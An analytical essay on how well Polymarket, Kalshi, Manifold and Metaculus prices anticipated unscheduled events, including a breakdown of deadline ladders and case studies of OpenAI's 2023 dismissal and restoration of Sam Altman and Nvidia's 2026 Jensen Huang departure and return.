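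Prices for unscheduled events varied widely by type. One day ahead, the median price was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, 0.76 for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 0.32 for military strikes and ceasefires. Secrecy can explain only part of this difference. Attackers gain from surprise, while talks need both sides' consent and usually follow public signals, but ceasefires also need consent and their prices were as low as those of strikes. The gap between talks and strikes was still 0.37 after Fan and colleagues adjusted for trading volume, the contract's age and its deadline. They found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning.

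The deadline mattered almost as much as the type of event. Traders often expected an event to happen, but later than it did. One day before the event, the median price was 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day of it and 0.78 for contracts that expired at least 90 days after it.

The 56% measures how much warning people could get from the prices, not whether traders misjudged the odds, since a low price before a surprise isn't necessarily a mistake. Fan and colleagues also found false alarms. Of 180 contracts that expired without the event in the 90 days before it happened, 35 had closed at 0.5 or higher on at least one day.

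### Splitting a ladder of prices

The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Polymarket had listed the question of a strike with 63 deadlines that year. A strike by the end of February is also a strike by the end of December, so the price should never fall as the deadline moves later, and the prices together can be read as one forecast of the date. Where a later deadline has a lower price, Fan and colleagues average the conflicting prices until the order is restored. This correction is rarely needed, since a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of days.

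Let F(d) be the price of the contract with deadline d. It splits into two factors:

F(d) = π × G(d)

Here π is the price of the last deadline, which is the chance that the event happens at all within the ladder. G(d) is the chance that it happens by date d if it happens. The split-population models of coups make the same division. A week before the strike, three of the deadlines looked like this:

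| Deadline | Price F(d) | G(d) = F(d)/0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 31 March | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 31 December | 0.75 | 1 |

Traders put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75%, and the chance that it would come within the week, if it came at all, at 27%. But someone who saw only the February contract would have concluded that a strike was unlikely.

The log score splits in the same way. Using logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, and only the three deadlines in the table, the forecast of 21 February scores:

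log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.267

−2.322 = −0.415 − 1.907

The −0.415 is the penalty for not being sure that a strike would happen, and the −1.907 is the penalty for not being sure that it would happen so soon. If the year had passed without a strike, the score would have been log₂ 0.25, or −2. That entire penalty would have been for the forecast of whether a strike would happen, since there would have been no date to predict.

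A penalty means little without something to compare it with. For whether, the comparison is the base rate, the share of similar ladders that ended in the event. For when, it is a forecast that keeps the same π but spreads it over the remaining days at a constant daily chance. On 21 February there were 313 days left, so a constant chance that adds up to 75% by the end of December gives:

1 − (1 − 0.75)^(7/313) ≈ 0.031

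This comparison forecast puts the chance of a strike within the week at 3%. Traders put it at 20%, about 6.6 times as high. Each doubling of the probability given to what happened counts as one bit, so the prices that day carried about 2.7 bits of information about timing.

On other days traders did badly. On 14 January they priced a strike by the end of the month at 0.78, leaving 0.22 for a later strike or none. The contract for 28 February traded near 0.60 on 30 January but had fallen to 0.07 by the day before the strike.

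### How much of the information concerns the date

Fan and colleagues repeated this calculation for every ladder and day with at least two recently traded deadlines, 12,573 ladder-days in total. On average, prices carried 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. They gave the actual outcome about 19% more probability than the base rate did, and the actual date about 3% more than a constant daily chance would. Timing made up 13% of the information.

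That fraction depends partly on the method and on the comparison. The timing score is zero by definition when no event comes, and no event came on two thirds of the ladder-days. On the other third, prices gave 0.11 bits of information about timing, which is more but still small. Prices reduced the timing penalty by 9% relative to a constant daily chance (interval −7% to 26%), so the true gain may be zero. They reduced it by 18% (interval 8% to 26%) relative to a forecast that also used how fast such events had usually happened. The intervals are wide because the 338 ladders come from only 45 conflicts, or storylines, and all the ladders on the United States and Iran may be right or wrong together.

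Nearly all the timing information (96%) came from days when traders already gave the event at least an even chance. When π was below 0.2, prices predicted the date less accurately than a constant daily probability did. I think this result matters most for rare shocks, because their contracts nearly always trade in that range before a crisis.

Even one day before an event, the dates implied by market prices were far off. Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 0.5 or higher as the date traders expected. Of the 50 events they could check, eight had no such deadline. For the other 42, the expected date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and it was within three days of the event for only 11.

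### Warnings, and why accuracy misleads

To turn a ladder into a warning for the next seven days, one has to read it between deadlines. Fan and colleagues assume a constant daily chance from each deadline to the next. In the Iran example, the chance of no strike was 0.80 by 28 February and 0.37 by 31 March, which is 31 days later. The chance of no strike by 7 March is then:

0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(7/31) ≈ 0.67

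The three prices imply a 33% chance of a strike within two weeks. Using the March contract instead would overstate that chance at 63%, because its price also covers the three weeks after 7 March.

Of the 12,573 ladder-days, 494 (3.9%) were followed by an event within seven days. The table compares two ways of reading the prices with a forecaster who always predicts 0%. Recall, precision and the lower two Brier scores are from Fan and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from their counts.

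| Seven-day forecast, warning at 50% | Warnings | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0 | 0% | – | 96.1% | 0.039 |
| Price of the first contract to expire at least a week ahead | about 890 | 43.5% | 24.1% | 92.4% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | about 210 | 18.8% | 44.5% | 95.9% | 0.033 |

A forecaster who never warns has the highest accuracy. The single contract has a worse Brier score than that forecaster because its price covers a longer period than the forecast. Only the whole ladder of contracts has a better Brier score, and at this threshold it misses four events in five. With a threshold low enough to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. The ladder's figure is about seven times the ordinary rate of events, though about three in four of its warnings were still false.

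Polymarket advertises its accuracy. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reports that its markets were 90% accurate a month ahead and 94% accurate four hours ahead, based on a dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough. But 74% of the Yes/No markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No, so anyone who always predicted No would have been right that often. Suppose 260 of 1,000 markets resolve Yes, and prices are on the right side of 50% in 904 of the 1,000. If all 96 errors were events that traders thought unlikely, traders missed 37% of the events that happened.

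McCullough argued that long-dated markets look accurate because many of their outcomes are clearly unlikely. One such market, on whether Gavin Newsom would win the 2024 presidential election, drew $54 million in trades, according to CoinDesk. Accuracy also depends on which markets are chosen. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections in which Polymarket was 67% accurate, Kalshi 78%, and the small exchange PredictIt 93%.

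Deadline ladders distort the count further, because a single event can settle dozens of markets. On 21 February, 25 markets with different deadlines for a strike on Iran were still trading. Seven had deadlines before the strike and resolved No, and all seven were priced below 0.5. The other 18 resolved Yes, and 8 of those were priced above 0.5. Counting each market separately gives 60% accuracy and 44% recall, even though all 25 depended on the same strike.

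### Who profits from getting the date right

Some traders can know a good deal about dates even when prices carry little information about them. To look for these traders, Fan and colleagues split the profit on each trade the same way they had split the score. Someone who bought 100 shares of the February contract at 20 cents on 21 February made $80. Of this, $6.67 came from betting that a strike would happen and $73.33 from betting that it would happen by the end of the month. The same number of shares in the December contract would have made $25, none of it from timing.

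Across 9.3 million trades, gains and losses from predicting when events would happen added up to $836 million, compared with $662 million from predicting whether they would happen, even though the market as a whole could barely predict the dates. To separate skill from luck, the researchers randomly reversed each account's bets 2,000 times and checked whether its real profit stood out. They estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts active in at least five ladders have real skill at timing, and that almost none have skill at predicting whether an event will happen. The timing skill persists. Of the accounts that stood out in the earlier half of the ladders, 22.5% did so again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

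Outsiders still can't use these accounts' trades as an early warning. Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether an event would come within three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus the past day's net buying by skilled, new and very large accounts. The AUC was 0.935 with prices alone and 0.923 with the buying included. The price probably already reflects the skilled traders' knowledge by the time their trades appear in a daily total. The test also averages over hundreds of ladders, so it would be weak evidence about rare cases like the six new accounts that reportedly made $1.2 million around the strike on Iran.

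### Events without a contract

All these figures leave out events that had no contract to trade at the time. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week beforehand, so the 43% for seven days ahead is a share of the other 132. As a share of all 208 it is about 27%, which means that a week ahead, nearly three quarters of the events had either a main contract below 0.5 or no main contract yet. The researchers also built their list from Polymarket's markets, so it excludes events that never had one.

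Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, studied 6,047 Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on Africa and Latin America to see which events get a contract. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the exchanges listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, and 4 directly on the civil war in Sudan. Adegbenro attributes this to exchanges preferring events that are easy to settle because they have a standard wording, an official source for the result and a known end date. On a scale from 0 to 4 for ease of settlement, sports and elections averaged almost 4, politics and governance 2.5, and security and conflict 0.7.

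Those averages cover only contracts that exist, so Adegbenro tested the explanation by compiling a separate list of 131 elections, referendums, coups, outbreaks of conflict and irregular exits of leaders, and checking which had been listed. Events in the third that was easiest to settle were 10 percentage points more likely to have a contract than those in the hardest third. This was half the gap Adegbenro had set in advance as the standard for success, so the test failed, though the list was too short to detect a modest effect reliably. Public attention can also outweigh the difficulty of settling a contract. Contracts on US military action against Venezuela were among the hardest to settle, but they attracted more money than any other political topic in the data.

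Exchanges have a reason to list contracts on AI developers because these companies get plenty of attention, and a chief executive's departure is easy to define in standard wording. A reversal of a company's legal structure or an unprecedented government order is harder to define until someone proposes it, and the proposal removes part of the surprise. Even for events that are easy to define, contracts may not exist early enough. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) reports that Kalshi had only two contracts on individual companies before November 2023, one on a possible TikTok ban and one on Google's antitrust case. Kalshi's prices therefore offered almost no information about OpenAI's board that autumn.

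### What carries over to companies

Large calibration studies mostly leave companies out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and has no category for them. "Finance" there means stock indices, interest rates and economic data, and technology launches are in an "Other" group that makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets. Politics is the nearest relative. Le fits a line between the log-odds of the price and the log-odds of the outcome:

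ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the price and P is the estimated chance of the event. When a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before they closed, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%. With the same slope, a price of 10 cents would correspond to about 2%. However, Le excluded trades below 5 cents, where contracts on rare shocks often trade.

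Cheap contracts generally seem to be overpriced. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that buyers of Kalshi contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, a contract bought for 5 cents pays out about one time in fifty. The pattern appeared at every level of trading volume.

The best evidence on companies comes from Bartlett and O'Hara, who compared Kalshi contracts about one company or person, including departures of chief executives, with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500. They averaged each contract's price over the first 80% of its trading, before the outcome became obvious. The typical single-company or single-person contract was overpriced by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the broad ones. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time.

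Traders in these markets like to bet that something will happen, and competition has not removed this bias. Someone who had only sold Yes on all the single-name contracts would have made $9.91 million. But the seller's worst losses would all have come on contracts that resolved Yes, where some buyers probably knew the answer, and there is no good way to hedge against that. The 4.5-point figure covers more than leadership changes, since the same category includes bets on which words executives will say to investors. It still suggests that a price of a few cents on a company shock is more likely to be too high than too low.

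Bartlett and O'Hara also give a reason to doubt that the result about accounts holds for companies. When trading at middling prices became heavily one-sided, its direction predicted the outcome in single-name contracts but not in broad ones. A few directors may be the only people who know a dismissal is coming, so an unexplained price move in a company contract may deserve more attention than the averages for geopolitical events suggest.

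The arithmetic of deadlines applies here in full, and prices are probably also a weak guide to timing when probabilities are low. Forced exits run at about 3% a year, so the ladder of deadline prices for an ordinary chief executive should sit well below 0.2 and is unlikely to contain useful information about the month of an exit.

The 56% figure does not carry over to AI development, because it depends on the mix of events. A board secretly preparing a dismissal looks more like a government planning a strike, while a restructuring that needs consent from regulators and investors looks more like talks. If the comparison holds, traders should give much better warning of restructurings than of dismissals. But this is only an analogy, and the low prices before ceasefires show how easily such an analogy can fail.

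### When the people involved can see the price

Nechepurenko argues that a public market price can be self-fulfilling. A director can look up the odds that the board will fire its chief executive, and an investor who privately doubts a leader may do nothing until they see from the price that others have doubts too. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the Polymarket price for Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day, where donors and party officials could see it. Biden withdrew the following month.

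The donors in this example had also watched the debate and read the polls, and nobody can observe the same month without the market, so its effect is hard to isolate. Nechepurenko concedes that the size of the effect is unknown. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, likewise treats feedback from prices to political outcomes as hard to rule out, which is weaker than evidence that it occurs. A market price could also help prevent the event it forecasts. A chief executive who sees the odds of dismissal rising can call the directors and win them back, and the forecast would then look wrong because it prompted the chief executive to act.

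One clear case comes from a company, though it is trivial. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders had bet on whether these words would be said on the call, in a market worth $84,000 according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). S&P Global (2026) also describes the episode as a stunt.

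Replacing a chief executive is a far bigger step than saying five words, so it is hard to imagine a board doing it to settle a bet. Changing the date of the announcement is much easier. A company that has already decided on a departure can announce it on 30 June or 1 July, and that choice determines whether the June contract pays out.

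## OpenAI's chief executive dismissed and restored, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday, and he was back in the job by the following Wednesday. Forecasters had almost no questions open on the dismissal before it happened, but they wrote dozens afterward on what would follow.

### From dismissal to return

Altman learned of his removal five to ten minutes before it took effect on 17 November 2023. OpenAI said a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours.

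On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday they appointed a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, hired Altman to lead a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

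### Questions that existed beforehand

The real-money exchanges offered no useful forecast before the dismissal on 17 November. Kalshi listed hardly any contracts on individual companies at that time, and its contract on OpenAI's next chief executive opened on 20 November. Polymarket's users created their contracts over the weekend of 18 November. On 18 November, the day after the dismissal, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2023) opened a question pairing OpenAI's next permanent chief executive with progress on AI safety.

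Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet play money on them, had a relevant market. The blogger Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). The market opened in September, and its probability held steady until the day of the dismissal, then collapsed. It was probably *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, a question about whether he would hold the post at the end of 2024.

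That question would have been a poor warning system even with well-informed traders. Under its rules, the answer is still Yes if Altman leaves and returns before the end of 2024, so a forecast of Yes was correct despite the crisis. The ordinary rate at which chief executives leave, 11.7% a year, gives about an 86% chance of still being in office fifteen months later, and an estimate based on that rate barely changes until there is news. The steady price suggests that nobody who knew of the board's plans traded on them heavily, though play money gave them little reason to.

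### Prices on Altman's return

Differences in timing and rules explain the large apparent disagreement between the exchanges. CoinDesk covered Polymarket in *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* and, a day later, in *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. The Kalshi prices come from Kalshi's own account of the week.

| When (US time) | Contract | Price |
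|---|---|---|
| Night of 19 November, after Shear's appointment | Polymarket: Altman back by 31 December 2023 | 10% |
| 20 November, by midday | Polymarket | as low as 18% |
| 20 November, afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% |
| 20 November, late evening | Polymarket | 55% |
| 20 November, evening, to 21 November, morning | Kalshi: Altman named next permanent chief executive by 31 December 2024 | about 60% |
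| 21 November, afternoon | Kalshi | up to 88% |
| 21 November, last price before the announcement | Kalshi | 76% |

Polymarket's 10% and Kalshi's 60% were prices from most of a day apart. Kalshi opened its contract at 4:45 pm Eastern time on Monday, when Polymarket's price was already back near 50%. Kalshi's price should also have been about five points higher because of the contracts' rules. If Altman had returned before the end of 2023, he would almost certainly have been the next permanent chief executive as well, so Kalshi's contract covered nearly every case that Polymarket's did and allowed another year.

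Manifold's question was harder to satisfy because it required Altman to return and then stay until the end of 2024. At some point during the crisis, a trader on Manifold bought Yes at 11% to 12%, close to Polymarket's low.

A second Polymarket contract, on whether Shear would be chief executive at the end of the week, traded at 68 cents when the contract on Altman's return stood at 55. The two prices could add up to more than 100% because Altman could have returned in December. But if Shear had a 68% chance of lasting the week, Altman had at most a 32% chance of replacing him by then, so at least 23 of Altman's 55 points were for a later return. Traders thought a return more likely than not, yet gave at most a 58% chance (0.32/0.55) that it would come within the week if it came at all. It came about a day later. The Shear contract was thinly traded, so the bound is rough, but the error is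 in the same direction as the one Fan and colleagues found for wars and ceasefires, where traders expected events later than they happened.

Kalshi describes Altman's return as "already a foregone conclusion" for its traders, but a price of 76% implies nearly a one in four chance that he would not return. Kalshi also says its traders favoured Altman from the start, but they started trading three days into the crisis, after Polymarket's traders had turned against him and then back in his favour.

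Polymarket's 10% price for Altman's return on Sunday night may have been reasonable. Traders had favoured his return until Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment, and a board that has just hired a replacement usually keeps to its decision. Monday's staff letter changed the position more than any announcement, because the company would have been worth little to either side without its employees. The news about Microsoft came the same day and made a return look less necessary. The prices also came from a small market. According to Struct, a site that shows Polymarket's records, 225 traders exchanged $367,000 on Altman's return over the contract's whole life.

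Metaculus asked a similar question without money at stake. In *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023), 59 forecasters ended at 93% that a majority would leave before 1 December, which proved correct. That figure shows little foresight, since the question stayed open until 30 November and OpenAI had named the new board more than a week earlier. On a similar Kalshi question, on the Wednesday morning, hours after the announcement, traders still gave D'Angelo, who stayed, up to a 17% chance of leaving and Sutskever, who lost his seat, about 80%.

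On Metaculus' question *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?*, 179 forecasters finished at 99% and earned a baseline score of 0.6. On this scale, a forecast of 50% throughout earns 0, and a certain and correct forecast throughout earns 100. The score is so low because the question resolved more than two years early and Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero.

### Markets on the reason

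Manifold's most popular market on why the board had acted attracted 1.7 million units of play money, but it was close to useless for several days. Its creator let anyone add an answer, and users did so without checking the existing list, so "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative" appeared as separate options. Traders eventually converged on one explanation, that Altman had manipulated directors in order to remove Helen Toner, a member of the board, but they split their bets among several wordings of it.

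If a prediction market pays out on every true answer, the prices of overlapping answers can add up to more than 100%. For example, if traders are 60% sure of one explanation and five answers describe it, each answer should trade near 60%, for a total of 300%. Readers can't tell whether the five answers are rival theories or versions of the same one. Paying out on every true answer also rewards vagueness, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The safest answer is one that can't be false, such as the board's own phrase about Altman's candour, which someone entered and the market's creator disqualified.

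A rival market used mutually exclusive answers and divided the payout among them. If the creator decided that the attempt to remove a director was 90% of the reason and something else was 10%, the answers would pay 90 and 10 cents. The result was easy to read, with traders heavily favouring the Toner story over theories about a secret technical breakthrough. But each price measured an expected share of the blame, so 60 cents could mean either a 60% chance that an answer was the only reason or certainty that it was 60% of the reason. Also, if the true story emerges later and isn't on a fixed list of answers, all the money ends up under "Other".

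Kalshi's contract on OpenAI's next chief executive could be resolved by an announcement from the company alone, but a market on the board's motives would have required somebody to decide what four people were thinking, and no wording could have supplied a source for that. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but published no written report. That May, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and that two executives had complained about his behaviour. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request and which accused Altman of a pattern of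 lying.

These accounts come from one side of the dispute, and Altman's supporters can cite the investigation. If the accounts are right, the traders' story was true but too narrow, since the clash over Toner would be one instance of a longer conflict. A strict market creator might give the Toner answer the full payout, and another might give it a quarter. Both could defend the decision, so traders were partly forecasting the creator's judgment.

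### Forecasts of a second departure

A crisis like this might be expected to leave traders too nervous about the next one. To test that, one can turn each forecast into a yearly risk. If p is the chance of departure and d the number of days left, a constant daily risk gives:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/d)

Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025?* (2024), the earliest forecast, opened on 3 February 2024. It ended at the site's minimum of 0.1%, but almost no time was left by then, so only its baseline score of 97.1 is informative about the crowd's earlier forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so 97.1 matches a steady 98% on Altman staying. An average of five and a half months remained while the question was open, so a 2% average chance of departure corresponds to about 4% a year.

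The later contracts include Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?*, its 2026 successor (listed on Solflare), and Polymarket's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?*. The yearly figures in the table use a mid-month date where the day is uncertain and an early date for the 2026 Kalshi prices.

| Date | Forecast | Chance of departure | As a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–December 2024 | Metaculus, leaves before 2025 | 2% on average | 4% |
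| September 2024 | Manifold, not in the post at the end of 2024 | 7% | 22% |
| April 2025 | Kalshi, change by the end of 2025 | 15% | 20% |
| March 2026 | Kalshi, change by the end of 2026 | 20% | 24% |
| 18 May 2026 | Polymarket, out before 2027 | 23% | 34% |
| June 2026 | Kalshi, change by the end of 2026 | 16% | 26% |
| June 2026 | Manifold, not continuously in the post to the end of 2026 | 13% | 22% |
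| 15 August 2026 | Polymarket, out before 2027 | 8% | 20% |

Metaculus shows no overreaction, since a yearly risk of 4% is close to the 3.2% rate of forced exits and well below the 11.7% rate for departures of any kind. Manifold users likewise put the chance of a second firing in 2024 at 1%, and gave Altman an 80% chance of being in office at the end of 2026 and 69% at the end of 2027, according to Manifold's *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically*. The drop from 80% to 69% implies an ordinary 14% risk of departure in 2027.

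The contracts from 2025 and 2026 imply a departure rate of about twice the ordinary one or more. General overpricing of such contracts is a better explanation than fear left over from 2023, which should have been strongest in 2024. In August 2026 Polymarket's traders gave Altman an 8% chance of leaving by the end of the year, Andy Jassy of Amazon 9%, and Sundar Pichai of Google 7%. At the ordinary rate, each would have about a 4.6% chance of leaving over those 138 days. The excess of roughly three points is similar to the 4.5 points by which Bartlett and O'Hara found contracts on single companies and people overpriced.

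The May price of 23% deserves the least weight. According to Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket's prices, the contract had risen six points in a week, but traders had exchanged only $11.89 in the previous day and the gap between bids and offers was five cents. Even a contract with many participants can involve little money. Struct (2024) records that the contract on a departure by the end of March 2025 attracted 1,288 traders and $84,000 in all, about $65 per trader.

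In 2026, commentators were far more confident than traders that Altman would leave. *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running* (Liverance, 2026) takes its title from a remark the analyst Jordi Visser made in June. *Scott Galloway Predicts Sam Altman Is Out as OpenAI CEO* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that a month later Galloway, a business professor, gave Altman six months, perhaps twelve, and expected Taylor to take over. A *Forbes* forecast said Altman would step aside during 2026 and that the most logical successor was Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. Traders on Manifold gave that forecast a 13% chance in March, and by July Simo had announced her own departure.

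Altman was still chief executive in early December 2026. If the daily risk had stayed where Polymarket's traders put it in August, the contract would have been worth about 1.6% on 5 December. His three years in office since returning are only slight evidence that the higher prices were wrong, because a chief executive with a 20% yearly risk of leaving still has a 51% chance of lasting three years, compared with 69% at the ordinary yearly risk of 11.7%.

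### Branwen's predictions of March 2024

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published a set of probabilities in March 2024, as the investigation was ending. Branwen had noticed that someone was leaking damaging details about Altman to *The New York Times*. Branwen thought the leaks most likely came from the losing side, trying to get its version out before the official one, and concluded that Altman had won.

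| Prediction | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altman still chief executive on 1 June 2024 | 85% | Yes |
| New board includes Altman | 60% | Yes, announced on 8 March |
| Sutskever leaves or has a smaller role by the end of 2024 | 90% | Yes, he left in May |
| Murati leaves or has a smaller role by the end of 2024 | 75% | Yes, she resigned in September |
| Full report not released | 85% | Correct |
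| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | No |
| Serious efforts to build chip factories continue | 75% | Depends on what counts as serious |

Without the last prediction, the Brier score is 0.057, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. Counting the chip prediction as wrong raises the score to 0.129, which is still good. Branwen was on the right side of 50% in all six clear cases. That would happen 22% of the time if those probabilities were accurate and the cases were independent, so the record isn't strong evidence that Branwen should have been more confident.

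However, most of these predictions followed from one judgement, that Altman had regained control, so several would have failed together if it had been wrong. The new board and the fate of the report were also settled within days. Predicting the departures of Sutskever and Murati was more impressive, particularly Murati's, which surprised many employees and won Branwen a $1,000 bet. Branwen was wrong to expect a full replacement board, since all three interim directors stayed.

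The 85% chance of Altman lasting until June looks odd beside the other numbers. It implies a 15% chance of him leaving in under three months, or about 50% a year at the same rate. Metaculus forecasters put the risk far lower at the time, and someone convinced that Altman had won should probably have agreed with them.

### What outsiders could have known in 2023

Some of the risk was visible before November. OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders, and the bylaws allowed a majority to remove another director without notice or a formal meeting. Three directors had left the board during 2023, leaving six. The four other than Altman and his ally Brockman were enough for a majority. An outsider therefore had good reason to put the risk above the ordinary 3.2% a year for forced exits, although the same facts would have looked unremarkable if no one had been dismissed that year.

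Most of what has since emerged was private at the time. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, and Sutskever had then taken his case to other directors. Murati had raised concerns about Altman's behaviour with the board and in a memo to Altman. Only a few people had seen the dossier. Anyone who knew all this could reasonably have expected a confrontation within months.

Even if outsiders had tripled the ordinary rate of forced exits to 9.6% a year, a generous adjustment, they would have put the chance of a dismissal in November 2023 at only 0.8%. A forecaster who published that figure would have understood OpenAI's board better than almost anyone, but would still have had no reason to expect a dismissal that month. Outsiders could therefore have foreseen the risk of a dismissal, but had no way to predict when it would happen.

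The board may also have been able to dismiss Altman only because it kept its plan secret. If his allies had known, they could have pressed the directors before the vote, as they did afterward when they helped him return within five days.

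## Nvidia's chief executive out and back, and trading on inside knowledge

Three years after OpenAI's crisis, the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, left and returned eleven days later. This time, some contracts were open before he left.

On Sunday 8 November 2026, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's staff about an affair with a business executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the suspicion. Nvidia announced an investigation the same day. On 11 November the press reported allegations of another affair, with an Nvidia employee, and on 12 November Huang resigned with immediate effect. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began searching for a permanent successor. On Sunday 22 November President Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, and the next morning Nvidia announced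 that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

### Prices before the resignation

Exchanges listed contracts on Huang's exit as soon as the affair became public. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives the prices on the afternoon of 9 November. Polymarket traders gave a 16% chance that Nvidia would announce his exit by the end of the year and a 22% chance that it would do so by the end of March 2027. Kalshi traders gave a 33% chance of an exit before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029.

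By ordinary standards, 16% was a serious warning. The usual rate of forced exits, 3.2% a year, implies a chance of about 0.5% over the 52 days that remained in 2026. Traders had raised that about 35-fold, as much as a monthly warning from the coup model raises the chance that a government falls. Spread evenly, though, 16% is a small risk on any one day:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^(1/52) ≈ 0.0033

For the three days in which Huang resigned, it comes to about 1%:

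1 − (1 − 0.16)^(3/52) ≈ 0.010

The 1% figure assumes that the risk was spread evenly, but traders may well have expected trouble early. If half of the 16 points belonged to the first week, the chance for the three days was about 3.5%. Polymarket's odds for its two deadlines mildly support the idea that the risk was concentrated early. They imply that if Huang was still in office at New Year, he had a 7% chance of leaving in the first quarter of 2027, a daily risk about a quarter of that before New Year.

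Kalshi's prices for the later deadlines are harder to believe. They imply a 28% chance that Huang would leave in the second half of 2027 and a 4% chance that he would leave in 2028, in each case if he was still in the job when the period began. The ordinary rate for departures of any kind is 11.7% a year, so at least one of those prices was probably wrong.

The market was also small on 9 November. Polymarket's exit contract had drawn about $305,000 in trades by then and more than $22.5 million by midday on 12 November (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite*). Nearly all the trading came with the new allegations or the resignation.

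### Prices before the return

On the day Huang resigned, Kalshi's traders favoured Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's high-performance computing business, at 37%, ahead of Kress at 19%. Around 14 November, Polymarket's traders gave Huang a 5.8% chance of rejoining by the end of the month, 10.8% by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. They already knew of an open letter in which employees, former employees and shareholders asked for him back.

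Early on 23 November the end-of-month contract cost 3 cents. The price could have fallen that far even if traders' estimate of the daily risk had not changed, because a constant daily risk that gives 5.8% over sixteen days gives 2.9% over the last eight.

On the evening of 22 November, Polymarket traders gave Huang about an 11% chance of becoming Nvidia's next chief executive, second to Buck, who led with only 13%. Shortly before the news, Kalshi traders put the chance of Huang's return at about 16% in a contract on whether the next chief would come from inside or outside the company. The prices of that contract's three outcomes added up to 106%, so they are only approximate probabilities.

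Kalshi's traders had also bet on whether Trump would publicly call for Huang's reinstatement, giving it a 20% chance before December and 38% before January. When he did so on Sunday night, those prices rose only to 74% and 83%, perhaps because traders were unsure that his post satisfied the resolution rule. On Polymarket, the price for Huang's return rose to about 19% by early Monday, so traders evidently thought the president's call made a return more likely but still improbable. After Nvidia's announcement, that price rose to 97%.

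### What two misses show

Grigera Naón concludes that the outcome weakened the case for prediction markets. The markets priced the exit at 16% and the later return at 11%. This looks bad, because if those prices were right and the two events were independent, both would happen less than 2% of the time. But people picked out these two contracts because the outcomes were surprising, and traders had priced many other contracts in the same fortnight.

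| Date of price | Contract | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Polymarket: exit announced by 31 December | 16% | Yes |
| 9 November | Kalshi: exit before January 2028 | 52% | Yes |
| 9 November | Kalshi: Huang testifies to Congress before January | 46% | Yes |
| 12 November | Kalshi: Huang testifies to Congress before January | 91% | Yes |
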